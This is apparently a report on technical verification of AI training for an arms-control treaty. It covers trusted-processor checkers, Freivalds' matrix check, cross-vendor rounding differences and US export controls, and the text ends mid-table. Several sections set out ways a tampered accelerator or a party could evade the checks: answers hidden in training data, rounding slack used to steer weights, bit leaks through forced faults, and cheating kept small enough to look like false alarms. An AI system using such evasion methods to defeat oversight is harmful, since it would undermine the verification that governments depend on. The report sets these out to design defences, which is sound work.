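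Brookhaven built a working CIVET in the early 1990s, and *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* reports that it was used on warheads and warhead parts in American exercises. Russian engineers later studied the design. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a single circuit board with four removable memory cards and no operating system. One card holds the program. The inspector supplies another, which holds a check code for every word of the program, and the board stops if a word doesn't match its code. Each side compiles the program itself and compares the two versions byte by byte. The two sides would pick chips at random from a large batch and destroy some of them for examination.

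The Russian team also listed ways to cheat such a system. Someone could disguise a memory chip as a capacitor, shine a hidden radioactive source through the wall, or put a radioactive label on the container that makes the software give a false result. A rare pattern in the training data could trigger a tampered accelerator in the same way. Some remedies are simple, such as measuring the circuit's voltage with the power off to check for a concealed battery.

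### A processor from before the treaty

Later devices were meant to be simple too, but most used more complicated computers. Kütt and Glaser review them:

| Device | What it checks | Computer inside |
|---|---|---|
| CIVET (Brookhaven) | Properties such as the presence of plutonium | A 16-bit Intel processor, with no operating system |
| TRIS (Sandia National Laboratories) | Gamma rays, compared with a stored recording of a genuine warhead | Two small computers running DOS in a tamper-proof case |
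| Next Generation Attribute Measurement System (United States) | Several agreed properties | A computer running Windows XP, with a simple 8-bit barrier chip |
| UK–Norway Initiative, second prototype | The ratio of two kinds of plutonium | An 8-bit controller with published software |
| IBX II (Princeton) | Gamma rays, compared with a stored recording | A 1970s processor design in an Apple IIe |

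Devices like TRIS need only minutes and a cheap detector, but somebody has to store the recording, which is secret. The British and Norwegian project, launched in 2007, was the first to pair a nuclear state with one that has no nuclear weapons. After thirty years of work, there was still no device that a host was content to use on classified items and that also left an inspector highly confident in the result.

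Kütt and Glaser address this distrust by using a processor designed before anyone thought of such inspections. The MOS 6502, from the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, against 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, drawn its full circuit and rebuilt it transistor by transistor, so inspectors know what a genuine one should contain. A chip this weak leaves little room for hidden functions, and its designers had no reason to add any that would defeat a treaty inspection. The prototype uses an Apple IIe from the early 1980s, but the argument depends on when the processor was designed.

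In tests, the Apple compared a reference object with one that had a weak extra radioactive source nearby. Each measurement took two to three minutes, and 150 readings of each object fell into two clearly separate groups. The tests used small laboratory sources, so they show that the old processor can do the arithmetic, but not how well the method would tell real warheads apart.

A 6502 is far too slow to replay a training run. If it managed 1,000 floating-point operations a second, it would need about 30,000 years to do what an H100 can do in one second at its peak. Hashing a 10-terabyte checkpoint at 1,000 bytes a second would take about 300 years. But a 6502 could compare two 32-byte hashes and light a lamp if they match. A facility could use a chip this simple for the final comparison, a somewhat larger one for hashing, and modern accelerators only for the training arithmetic.

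Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) also tried to do without chips in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. They used neutrons and non-electronic detectors to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. Training has no such physical signature, so a replay needs a computer.

### A small checker and a fast machine

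Naci Cankaya, who ran the experiments on bit-exact inference, divides the work in this way in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Each side has a trusted computing base, the smallest set of hardware and software that it must trust for a result to be sound. Cankaya calls this part the instructor. The accelerator that does the heavy work is the executor, and nobody has to trust it. A replay would go as follows:

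1. The instructor receives the starting checkpoint, the data and the declared result, and checks them against the commitments.
2. It passes the checkpoint and data to the executor, but holds back the declared result.
3. The executor runs the training steps and returns its own result.
4. The instructor compares the two and gives a verdict.

An accelerator made by the inspected party's own industry could have been altered to take its answer from a message hidden in the training data. The system overview concludes that the executor can pass only by computing correctly, since it never receives the declared result, but that is too strong for such a chip. The inspector therefore needs some further check on the arithmetic.

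The instructor can be small because it only has to compare bits, manage memory, read file headers and check that both sides have signed the code. Engineers could build it from FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture, and prove mathematically that a design this small works as specified.

Both sides still need to control what passes between the machines. In Cankaya's design, the only equipment that both must inspect is made of parts with no logic in them. One such part is an optical splitter, two glass fibres fused together that copy a signal to both sides at once. It is easy to examine under a microscope. Other optical parts let light through in one direction only. Before a verdict leaves the room, the inspected party's relay turns it from light into electricity and back, which removes anything the inspector's machine might have hidden in the colour or timing of the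 light. A splitter after the relay sends a copy back to the inspector's machine, so the party can't change the verdict on its way out.

### Three machines and one leaked bit

Each of the overview's three clusters would pair an instructor with an executor, and the clusters must agree before any verdict leaves the room. The overview separates three kinds of failure. If the party can't produce a file that matches its commitment, it fails the inspection outright. If all the machines show a mismatch in the result, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, and an investigation follows. If the machines disagree with each other, no verdict leaves the room and the disagreement needs investigating.

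An inspector could learn one bit of the weights by forcing a disagreement, even though the room then releases nothing. The inspector's machine could output the correct result if a chosen bit is 0 and a false one if it is 1, so the inspector would know the bit is 1 when the room releases no result. The overview takes this point from the cryptographers Yen and Joye and limits faults because of it.

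The third machine also helps the parties tell which machine failed, which they couldn't do from a disagreement between two. When three machines disagree, one usually differs from the other two, and a machine that kept doing so would bring suspicion on its owner. This works only if the devices that compare the verdicts record which machine differed, and the parties would have to count that record as part of the leak.

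Aircraft, railways and spacecraft have long used redundant computers that act on a result only when they agree, though mostly to survive faults rather than to stop attackers. An attacker can plan for the comparison, so the defence depends on the three machines having different weaknesses. This means using different suppliers and as little common code as possible.

### What the commenters objected to

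The system overview appeared online as a draft that invited readers to find mistakes, and they found several. One argued that bit-exact replay has to hold across the whole software stack at once, and that any update can break it. This reader expected the burden to fall on honest and forbidden work alike, so that developers would move serious work to hardware outside the scheme. Cankaya replied that repeated runs of a finished model usually give identical results already. The reader accepted this for inference but maintained that training is much harder. Cankaya also suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready, so the design isn't yet a worked-out plan for replaying training runs.

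A second objection is that if the machines often raise false alarms, a cheat can keep its violations small enough that the alarms they trigger also look false, and the inspector will gradually learn to dismiss them. The reader who raised this was thinking of AI programs that judge whether a model's use was permitted, which often make mistakes. An exact comparison of training results should raise fewer false alarms, but any rounding difference between the three machines would bring the problem back.

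Readers also pointed out problems that a replay room can't solve. A government could run a data centre that the inspector doesn't know about, and Cankaya agreed that finding such sites is an unsolved problem that the draft doesn't address. Training spread over several sites would send vast amounts of data between buildings, and Cankaya would sample those links at random. Another reader worried that the inspected party has too much say over how the sampling works and how many faults to allow. This is the easiest to fix, because the treaty can let the inspector choose the segments after the inspected party has committed its record, as replay already requires.

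### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplying large matrices. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found that checking such a product takes far less work than computing it. This check could catch what withholding the answer misses, because a chip that secretly did something else would return a wrong product.

Suppose a distrusted chip receives matrices A and B and returns C, claiming that AB = C. The checker picks a random vector r, a list of zeros and ones, and tests whether

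$$A(Br) = Cr$$

Computing A(Br), with Br first, avoids having to multiply A by B. Multiplying an n by n matrix by a vector takes n² multiplications, so computing Br, A(Br) and Cr takes 3n² in total. The ordinary method of computing AB takes n³. For 4096 by 4096 matrices, the check therefore takes 3/4096, or about 1/1365, as many multiplications as computing AB that way.

A small example shows how it can miss. Take

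$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose the chip returns 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but Cr is (41, 94), so the check fails and exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides come to (19, 43) and the error escapes, because the zero removes the column that contains it. Two of the four possible vectors catch this error and two miss it.

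A random vector r misses an error in C with a probability of at most one half, whatever the error is. If C is wrong, AB − C has a non-zero entry somewhere, say in column j. With the other entries of r fixed, the product of r and the row containing that entry can be zero for at most one of the two possible values of r's entry in position j. Twenty independent vectors all miss the error with a probability of less than one in a million, and checking all twenty takes about 1.5% of the computation needed for the multiplication.

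The checker must choose r after the chip has returned C. A chip that received r in advance could alter C so that the errors cancel out in the check.

The checker still has to read all three matrices, which at this size take up about 100 megabytes at two bytes per number. An H100 at its peak would compute the product in roughly a seventh of a millisecond, so a checker that kept pace would have to read about 700 gigabytes a second for each accelerator. It would also have to do 360 billion multiplications a second for each vector it tried. A small chip can't do that, so either the accelerators would have to wait for it, or it would check only some of the products, chosen at random after the accelerator had committed to all of them. The checker would also have to repeat the steps that aren't matrix products, such as the optimiser's updates, though these are a small part of the work.

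### Why rounding gets in the way

Freivalds' proof assumes exact arithmetic. An accelerator rounds, so even an honestly computed C differs slightly from AB, and the checker rounds its sums as well. The two sides of the test almost never agree exactly, so the checker has to accept a small difference.

That gap leaves room to cheat. Suppose the entries of C lie between 1 and 2 and the chip stores them in BF16, where neighbouring values are 1/128 apart. Rounding typically moves each entry by about 0.002. A random vector adds up about 2,048 of the 4,096 entries in a row, and the sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number, so an honest chip's sum is off by about 0.1. If the checker allows three times that, a chip could change one entry from 1.0 to 1.3, nearly 40 steps of the number format, and still pass. Using more vectors gives a better estimate of the total error in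 the row, but can't expose a change that is small compared with the total error from honest rounding.

A tampered chip could use that room to shift the result of every multiplication, over a thousand steps, in a direction its designer chose. Nobody seems to have measured how far such changes could steer a large model.

Integer arithmetic avoids the rounding problem. Slalom, a 2019 system by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, converts a neural network's numbers to integers, sends the large multiplications to an untrusted GPU and checks the answers by Freivalds' method in a protected part of an ordinary processor. Image-recognition networks ran 6 to 20 times faster this way than when the protected part did all the work. But these networks were already trained, and modern training uses floating-point numbers throughout. To use the check in this form, a treaty would either have to make developers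 change their arithmetic or else have the replay reproduce the original chip's rounding exactly.

### Trusted slow chips and distrusted fast ones

Other researchers have built hardware that divides the work the same way. The system overview cites TrustGuard, in which a small chip called a sentry sits between a distrusted processor and the outside world. The processor sends the sentry a record of what it did. The sentry repeats the arithmetic, checks the memory cryptographically and holds back all output until the checks pass. The sentry's prototype takes 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough for a mathematical proof that the design is correct. The sentry can be small because the processor still does the scheduling and memory management, which make up most of a processor's complexity.

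TrustGuard would save little on an AI accelerator, because most of the accelerator's work is arithmetic and a sentry that repeated all of it would have to be as fast as the accelerator. Freivalds' check would be the natural substitute for repeating the arithmetic.

SAFER PATH, which the overview also describes, has a small trusted part that controls how a program runs across banks of distrusted commercial processors. Its security depends on the processors being of different kinds. The prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip, so it showed that the control scheme works but didn't test the protection that different kinds of processors should provide.

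In 2016 Riad Wahby and colleagues studied the case closest to a treaty's, in which the trusted chip comes from an older factory and the fast chip from an advanced one that the owner doesn't control. The fast chip returns its answer with a mathematical proof that the answer is right, and the trusted chip checks the proof. This is worth doing only if producing and checking the proof takes fewer resources than running the computation on the trusted chip. Their design, Zebra, met that condition for some kinds of computation, but proofs for training a large model still take far too much computing power.

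The approach suits rivals because neither has to buy the other's best chips for the part it trusts. China and the United States could each make their own checkers at home with older processes. Older chips also have larger features, which makes them easier to inspect under a microscope.

### Machines of different makes

If each side builds its cluster from chips it trusts, the American machines will probably be Nvidia's and the Chinese ones Huawei's. When both clusters replay an honest American run and the comparison is exact, the Nvidia cluster reproduces the declared bits and reports a match. The Huawei cluster adds numbers in a different order, gets slightly different weights and reports a mismatch. The room therefore releases nothing for any honest segment.

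The overview answers that the machines need only release identical verdicts, which is possible on different hardware. It adds that a machine can reproduce another chip's order of addition if it knows enough about that chip. Without such a method, or an arithmetic that both makers' chips follow, cross-checking works only between chips of the same make, and those can share a flaw:

| Machines in the room | Do honest exact results agree? | Would a flaw in every chip of one make show up? |
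|---|---|---|
| All of the original make | Yes | No, because every machine would have it |
| Different makes, each with its usual kernels | No | Not reliably, because honest rounding also causes mismatches |
| Different makes that produce the same bits | Yes | Yes, if it changes the result and the makers don't share it |

Freivalds' check lets any processor test whether a matrix C is close to the product AB without copying the original chip's order of addition, but it can't show that C has exactly the declared bits.

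The parties could also let the machines accept results that are close but not identical. Some honest segments would then fall near the cutoff, where one machine would accept them and another would not. If that happened in 1% of 300 replays, there would be three disagreements on average. If the treaty allowed three unexplained faults, an honest party would exceed that number about 35% of the time.

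## How Nvidia and Chinese accelerators differ in practice

Differences between manufacturers' chips are a problem for a treaty only if the two sides train on different chips. As of late 2026, they do to some extent. But most public evidence about Chinese chips concerns inference, and some of the best-known claims about training on them come from unnamed sources.

### What Chinese developers train on

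Huawei has published the most detailed accounts of training on Chinese chips. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes training a language model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend chips. The run's utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that it used, was a little over 52%. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, trained on about 6,000 Ascends at 30% utilisation. Huawei sells these chips, so it had good reason to make the runs look successful, but the first report describes the cluster's layout in enough detail to show what an American inspector would have to copy.

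Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), the developer of the GLM models, said in January 2026 it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, on Huawei's Atlas servers with MindSpore, Huawei's counterpart to PyTorch, according to Invezz's *China's Zhipu trains AI image model on Huawei Ascend chips amid sanctions* (2026). *Refining Words in Pictures* notes that the company didn't disclose how many chips or how much compute the training used.

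The evidence is weaker for GLM-5, Zhipu's 744-billion-parameter language model. A Hugging Face blog post, *GLM-5: China's First Public AI Company Ships a Frontier Model*, cites Reuters for the claim that Zhipu trained it entirely on Ascend chips. Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes adapting the model for inference on seven makes of Chinese chip, but its section on training infrastructure doesn't name the chip used. The team also tried a CUDA kernel during reinforcement learning, which suggests that at least some of the training ran on Nvidia hardware.

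Zhipu's larger announcements don't settle the question either. Zhipu says it serves its GLM-5.3-Flash model on more than 100,000 Chinese chips (Global Times, *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*), but serving is inference, not training. It has also finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese AI chips (TechNode, *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips*, 2026).

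DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, according to its December 2024 report on the model. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, couldn't complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia for training. STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported on 3 November 2026 that DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model on Ascends, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) names the Ascend 950 as the chip. The Ascend code DeepSeek has released so far is for running models. In December it published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascends, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference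 code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

In June a team from Huawei and several Shenzhen institutes said that it had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on at least 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Post-training adjusts a model after it has learned from bulk text. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, adds that Chinese chipmakers have done well at inference but have struggled with training. One model can therefore be trained on two chip families, so an inspector might need one replay facility for the first part of the training record and another for the rest.

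For now, American inspectors could probably replay many Chinese runs on their own Nvidia chips. That would change if DeepSeek trains V5 on Ascend chips in 2027.

### Two designs for the same sum

An Ascend core has two main parts. According to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a "cube" unit multiplies matrices, and a vector unit handles operations on individual numbers and simple sums. The table compares these chips with Nvidia's on the points that affect a replay:

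| | Nvidia | Huawei Ascend | Effect on a replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix unit | The A100 adds eight BF16 products at a time | The cube multiplies 16 × 16 blocks in 16-bit formats, so it adds 16 products at a time | Long sums round at different points |
| Other arithmetic | Many threads, each able to take its own path through the code | One instruction acts on a whole row of numbers | Engineers have to rewrite kernels, which can change the order of addition |
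| 8-bit formats | Two versions of FP8; Blackwell adds MXFP8 and MXFP4 | The 950 has FP8, MXFP8, MXFP4 and HiFloat8 | The chips share some formats, but Nvidia has no HiFloat8 |
| Results too large for a 16-bit format | Become infinity | Early Ascends put in the largest number the format can hold; later ones offer both behaviours | One run may skip a faulty step while the other carries on |
| Very small numbers | A compiler setting can turn them into zero | Engineers would need to test each chip and kernel | Tiny gradients may vanish on one chip only |
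| Built-in functions | Special circuits approximate exponentials and reciprocals | The vector unit has its own approximations | The last binary digits can differ |
| Software | CUDA, with cuBLAS for matrices and NCCL for the network | CANN, with its own operator library and HCCL for the network | The same model code calls different kernels |
| Memory per chip | 141 GB on an H200 | 64 GB on a 910C, 144 GB on a 950DT | Less memory forces developers to cut matrices into more pieces |
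| Chips wired as one unit | 72 in a Blackwell rack | 384 in Huawei's 910C system | The network adds gradients in a different pattern |

The 950DT is the training version of Huawei's 950. *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT, lists its bandwidth as 4 terabytes a second to memory and 2 terabytes a second to other chips. The 950DT is much closer to Nvidia's hardware in capacity than the 910C is. That would let an inspector reuse more of the original layout, but its matrix units would still add numbers differently from Nvidia's.

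An engineer can write a kernel that adds numbers in the same order as another chip's matrix unit, but that kernel can use only part, or none, of the fast circuit that makes the accelerator worth buying.

### Eight-bit numbers that round differently

Developers increasingly train in 8-bit formats, which take half the memory of 16-bit ones. Eight bits allow only 256 patterns, so the choice of format matters a great deal. The 8-bit floating-point format, FP8, comes in two versions. E4M3 keeps three binary digits after the leading digit, while E5M2 keeps two but covers a wider range.

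Huawei published its own format in *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning* (2024). HiFloat8 varies the precision with the size of the number. *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (2026) gives the rule. Let e be the power of two at or just below the number's size. Then the number of precision digits is

$$n = \begin{cases}3 & |e| \le 3\\ 2 & 3 < |e| \le 7\\ 1 & 7 < |e| \le 15\\ 0 & |e| > 15\end{cases}$$

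and the gap between neighbouring values is 2^(e−n). For the number 300, e is 8 because 2^8 is 256, so n is 1 and the gap is 128. The nearest values are 256 and 384, and 300 rounds to 256. The same number ends up somewhere else in each version of FP8:

| Number | FP8 (E4M3) | FP8 (E5M2) | HiFloat8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.125 | 1 | 1.125 |
| 18.5 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 300 | 288 | 320 | 256 |
| 1,000 | Too large (the limit is 448) | 1,024 | 1,024 |

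Training software usually multiplies a group of numbers by a scaling factor before rounding, to keep them in the range where the format is most precise. The figures in the table therefore overstate the errors in a real run, but both chips would also have to use the same scaling factor.

An inspector can copy this kind of rounding fairly easily because the rule is public and short. A kernel on an Nvidia chip could apply HiFloat8's rounding in software, though this would be slower. If the two sides agreed to train in MXFP8, which both the Ascend 950 and Nvidia's Blackwell support, the final rounding would follow the same rule on both chips. But the chips would still round the partial sums differently, and when a sum falls near a rounding boundary, a tiny difference can move the 8-bit result a whole step.

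### A hundred kinds of operation

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in training, but much less of the work of reproducing a run. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, which took part in the post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, profiled a single training step on 910C chips in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026). Excluding communication, the step launched 206,503 kernels of 101 kinds. Matrix kernels took a third of the computing time. The rest went to operations such as attention's selection steps, additions and copies, which often spent more time moving numbers than calculating. About 40,000 launches converted numbers between formats, and any conversion to a shorter format rounds.

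To repeat this step exactly on Nvidia chips, an inspector would have to match every kind of operation that rounds, including sums and the exponentials in attention. A few operations, such as copying, change no numbers and don't need matching.

These kernels also change often. The institute began with a published recipe that reached 11.67% utilisation and raised it to 34.22% by fusing small kernels into larger ones and by having an AI agent rewrite kernels. The agent keeps a new version if it passes a correctness test and runs faster. A correct kernel can still add its terms in a different order, so an inspector couldn't rely on the published recipe to replay the run. The recipe would also be slower, needing about 1,760 chips to match 600 chips running at the higher utilisation.

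Developers mostly move models between the two families through PyTorch. Huawei's add-on torch_npu translates each PyTorch operation into a CANN kernel, so the arithmetic can be quite different even when the model's code changes little. DeepSeek and Huawei have been trying to make the move easier. Reuters' *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) describes their joint work on Ascend software and a system of 128 linked Ascend 950s, and DeepSeek's promotion of TileLang, a language for writing kernels. TileLang also supports Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips, according to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026). One program can then run on several makes of chip, which would help an inspector read and port it, although the compiler still produces different machine code for each make.

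Memory size also affects the arithmetic. The institute had to split matrices across several 910Cs because each offers only 64 GB. Huawei's Pangu Ultra run used 8,192 chips to train 128 copies of the model, with each copy's layers cut into eight stages and each stage spread over eight chips. One of the matrix products in each layer adds 28,672 terms per entry. Under the usual way of splitting, each of the eight chips adds 3,584 terms and the network combines the eight partial sums. Huawei merged some of these network steps with the multiplication in a single kernel. A replay on chips with more memory could avoid the split, but the inspector would still have to add the terms in the same eight groups, because the rounding would otherwise differ. Conversely, a run laid out for 141 GB chips might not fit on 64 GB chips without constantly moving data in and out of memory.

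### When rounding changes a choice

DeepSeek's recent models and GLM-5 use sparse attention, in which the model attends only to the earlier tokens it scores as most relevant. GLM-5 picks 2,048 tokens. When tokens near the cutoff have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which ones are picked, just as it can change which experts the router picks in a mixture-of-experts model.

During reinforcement learning at Zhipu, the model's performance collapsed after a few steps when it used a fast selection kernel written in CUDA or TileLang, whose results could vary from run to run. Training went well with PyTorch's standard selection function, which was slightly slower but deterministic. The problem was a mismatch between the program that generated the answers and the program that learned from them. Zhipu doesn't present it as a difference between Nvidia and Chinese chips, but moving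 the selection to another chip family would affect the same close calls.

Zhipu also discards individual tokens from training when the probabilities that the two programs assign to them differ by more than a factor of two. Rounding could put a token just over that threshold on one chip and just under it on the other.

Huawei's msProbe tool is for developers who move a model from Nvidia to Ascend chips and find that it behaves differently. It records the numbers going into and out of each operation on both machines and compares them. The results include the largest errors, the share of numbers that agree to within one part in a thousand, and the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in exact proportion. Developers use these measures to find a broken operation, and they expect small differences everywhere else. An inspector could use the same comparison to find where a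 replay first went wrong. The inspector would need stricter rules for what counts as a match, since a party could increase every number in a list by 1% and the cosine similarity would still be exactly 1.

### Three chip families in one company

American developers don't all use Nvidia either. According to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), most of the training and inference infrastructure for Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 consists of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A Chinese inspector with every model of Nvidia chip would still lack matching hardware for much of that infrastructure. Agreeing error limits for each pair of chip families, as suggested earlier, would also take more work. If developers came to train on all three American families and the seven Chinese makes that GLM-5 can run on, there would be 21 pairs of American and Chinese chips.

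Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, and aims for the same answer quality on each. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first sent requests to the wrong servers and was unrelated to the make of chip. The other two affected only TPUs.

One was a faulty setting on the TPU servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai characters in the middle of the answer.

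The other problem began with rounding. Claude's probabilities are 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's vector unit works in 32 bits, and the compiler was allowed to switch some operations to 32 bits for speed. As a result, two parts of the program compared numbers at different precision and could disagree on the most likely next word, which sometimes dropped out. Anthropic patched the symptom in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the patch, which exposed a second bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely words. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code gave the right answers on ordinary processors.

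These were faults in serving a finished model, but developers who train on TPUs use the same compiler. If a bug like this one affected an honest training run, a replay on any other chip family would produce a mismatch, and the inspected party would have to prove that its own compiler caused it. That could be difficult, because the bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. An inspector who logged every operation to find the first mismatch might make the fault disappear.

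Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one and moved more operations to 32 bits, accepting a small loss of speed. Treaty parties could ask developers to make the same changes before a declared run begins, starting with the operations that choose between discrete options.

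## Export controls and buying the other side's chips

An inspector that wants an exact match on the other side's chips has to get hold of those chips first. American law is the larger obstacle, because Washington claims control over Nvidia's chips wherever they go and over Huawei's as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules, which it calls the Export Administration Regulations. The obstacles differ with who wants the chips and where they will run:

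| Transaction | Main obstacle | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| An American inspector obtains Ascend chips | US guidance that treats dealing in them as a probable violation | Washington, and Beijing if the chips leave China |
| A Chinese inspector imports current Nvidia chips | US licensing, and Chinese customs | Both governments |
| A facility in a third country holds both | US rules on the host country, the owner and the amount of computing | Both governments, and the host |
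| Inspectors use the other side's chips remotely | US rule of November 2026 on remote access | Mostly Washington |

### American inspectors and Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025 BIS issued guidance on Chinese AI chips that named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The guidance relies on the foreign direct product rule, under which a chip made abroad can fall under American law if its makers used American design software or factory equipment. Nearly every advanced chip meets that test, so BIS presumes that the Ascends needed an American licence and were made without one.

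That presumption affects buyers because of General Prohibition Ten. This rule forbids people to buy, use, store, transport or service goods that they know someone supplied in breach of the export rules. Mondaq (2026) explains that it also binds people and companies outside the United States. In its first announcement, BIS claimed that using Ascends anywhere in the world broke American rules, but it soon replaced this with a warning about the risk.

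Under an exception in the guidance, BIS doesn't intend to act against anyone who obtains a chip only to find out what it can do through analysis or testing, including destructive testing. That should cover inspectors opening some Ascends to examine them under a microscope, and perhaps the few sample chips that emulation may need. It would be a stretch to apply it to 600 Ascends replaying training runs for years.

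The BIS guidance applied existing rules to particular chips, so it depends on those rules, which remain in place. The November 2026 rule repealed several other controls but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS could apply the same reasoning to the Ascend 950, which came out after the guidance and which DeepSeek reportedly plans to use for its V5 model.

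An American inspectorate couldn't use BIS's standing exemptions, called licence exceptions, because BIS's *License Exceptions* (2025) limits them to General Prohibitions One, Two, Three and Eight. It would need specific permission, which should be easy to get if the US government has signed the treaty, since BIS is part of that government. The permission would have to cover repairs too, because Huawei has been on the Entity List, the American list of restricted companies, since 2019, and sending a faulty card back to it would normally need a licence.

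Beijing would have to let the chips leave China. Huawei has offered Ascend chips to customers in the Middle East and Southeast Asia, which suggests that China has no general ban on exporting them. But it could restrict exports quickly. In October 2025 it announced license requirements for some foreign-made goods that contain Chinese rare earths, similar to US controls on foreign-made goods. China suspended the requirements a few weeks later as part of a trade truce.

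### Chinese inspectors and current Nvidia chips

BIS requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, or to send them anywhere to an organisation that is based in China or has a parent company there. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 in which BIS confirmed the rule on organisations. A Chinese inspectorate therefore couldn't avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary in Germany.

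In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of some advanced chips to China, and in January BIS set out the terms in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS decides case by case on chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

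$$1{,}979 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800$$

Nvidia's B200, one of its Blackwell chips, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 36,000. The H200 therefore qualifies for review and the B200 doesn't.

The January rule also limits sales to China to half the volume sold in the United States. Buyers have to check who gets remote access to the chips, and an independent laboratory has to test the chips before they ship, to confirm that they are no faster than declared. But a Chinese inspector worried about tampering would see the test as another point where someone in the United States could handle the chips.

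According to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or about 750,000 in all. In July an American trade official said very few had shipped, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. In late 2025 Chinese regulators also reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. A Chinese government replay facility would be state-funded, so its inspectors would need an exemption from that policy as well as an American licence.

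H200s would be of limited use even if they arrived. They have the same processor design as the H100, so they might reproduce a run done on H100s, though inspectors would have to test this. They couldn't reproduce a run done on Blackwells, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

A Chinese inspector may not need to import anything to replay an American run. The American company will probably insist that its weights stay in the United States, so the replay chips would have to be there too. Export licensing applies to goods that leave the country or change hands abroad, so a Chinese inspectorate that bought Blackwell chips in the United States and kept them there would seem to have exported nothing. But it couldn't take the chips home, and the US government could seize them.

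### A shared facility in a third country

Using a neutral country avoids that problem but makes a rule relevant that BIS announced on 15 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from evading the controls by renting American chips in other countries.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect on 19 November, when the government published it. Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with more computing than the rule allows have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Global News also reported that the rule applied immediately, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that it would apply after 90 days.

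The host country matters first for a replay facility, because Nvidia chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or is owned by one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Singapore might otherwise have been an obvious host, since it has a laboratory that the OPCW has used. Austria and Switzerland, where many international organisations are based, are not on the list.

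If a Chinese agency or company owned the facility, its Nvidia chips would need a licence wherever it was located. An international body based in Geneva would not have a Chinese parent, even if China paid half its costs and supplied half its staff.

Then there is size. The rule requires a licence anywhere in the world for chips in a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to or for companies based in China or about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* reports TechCrunch's estimate that this is about 750 H100s or H200s, and the TPP figures agree. The same threshold is only about 333 B200s:

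| Replay facility | Total TPP | Above 12 million? |
|---|---|---|
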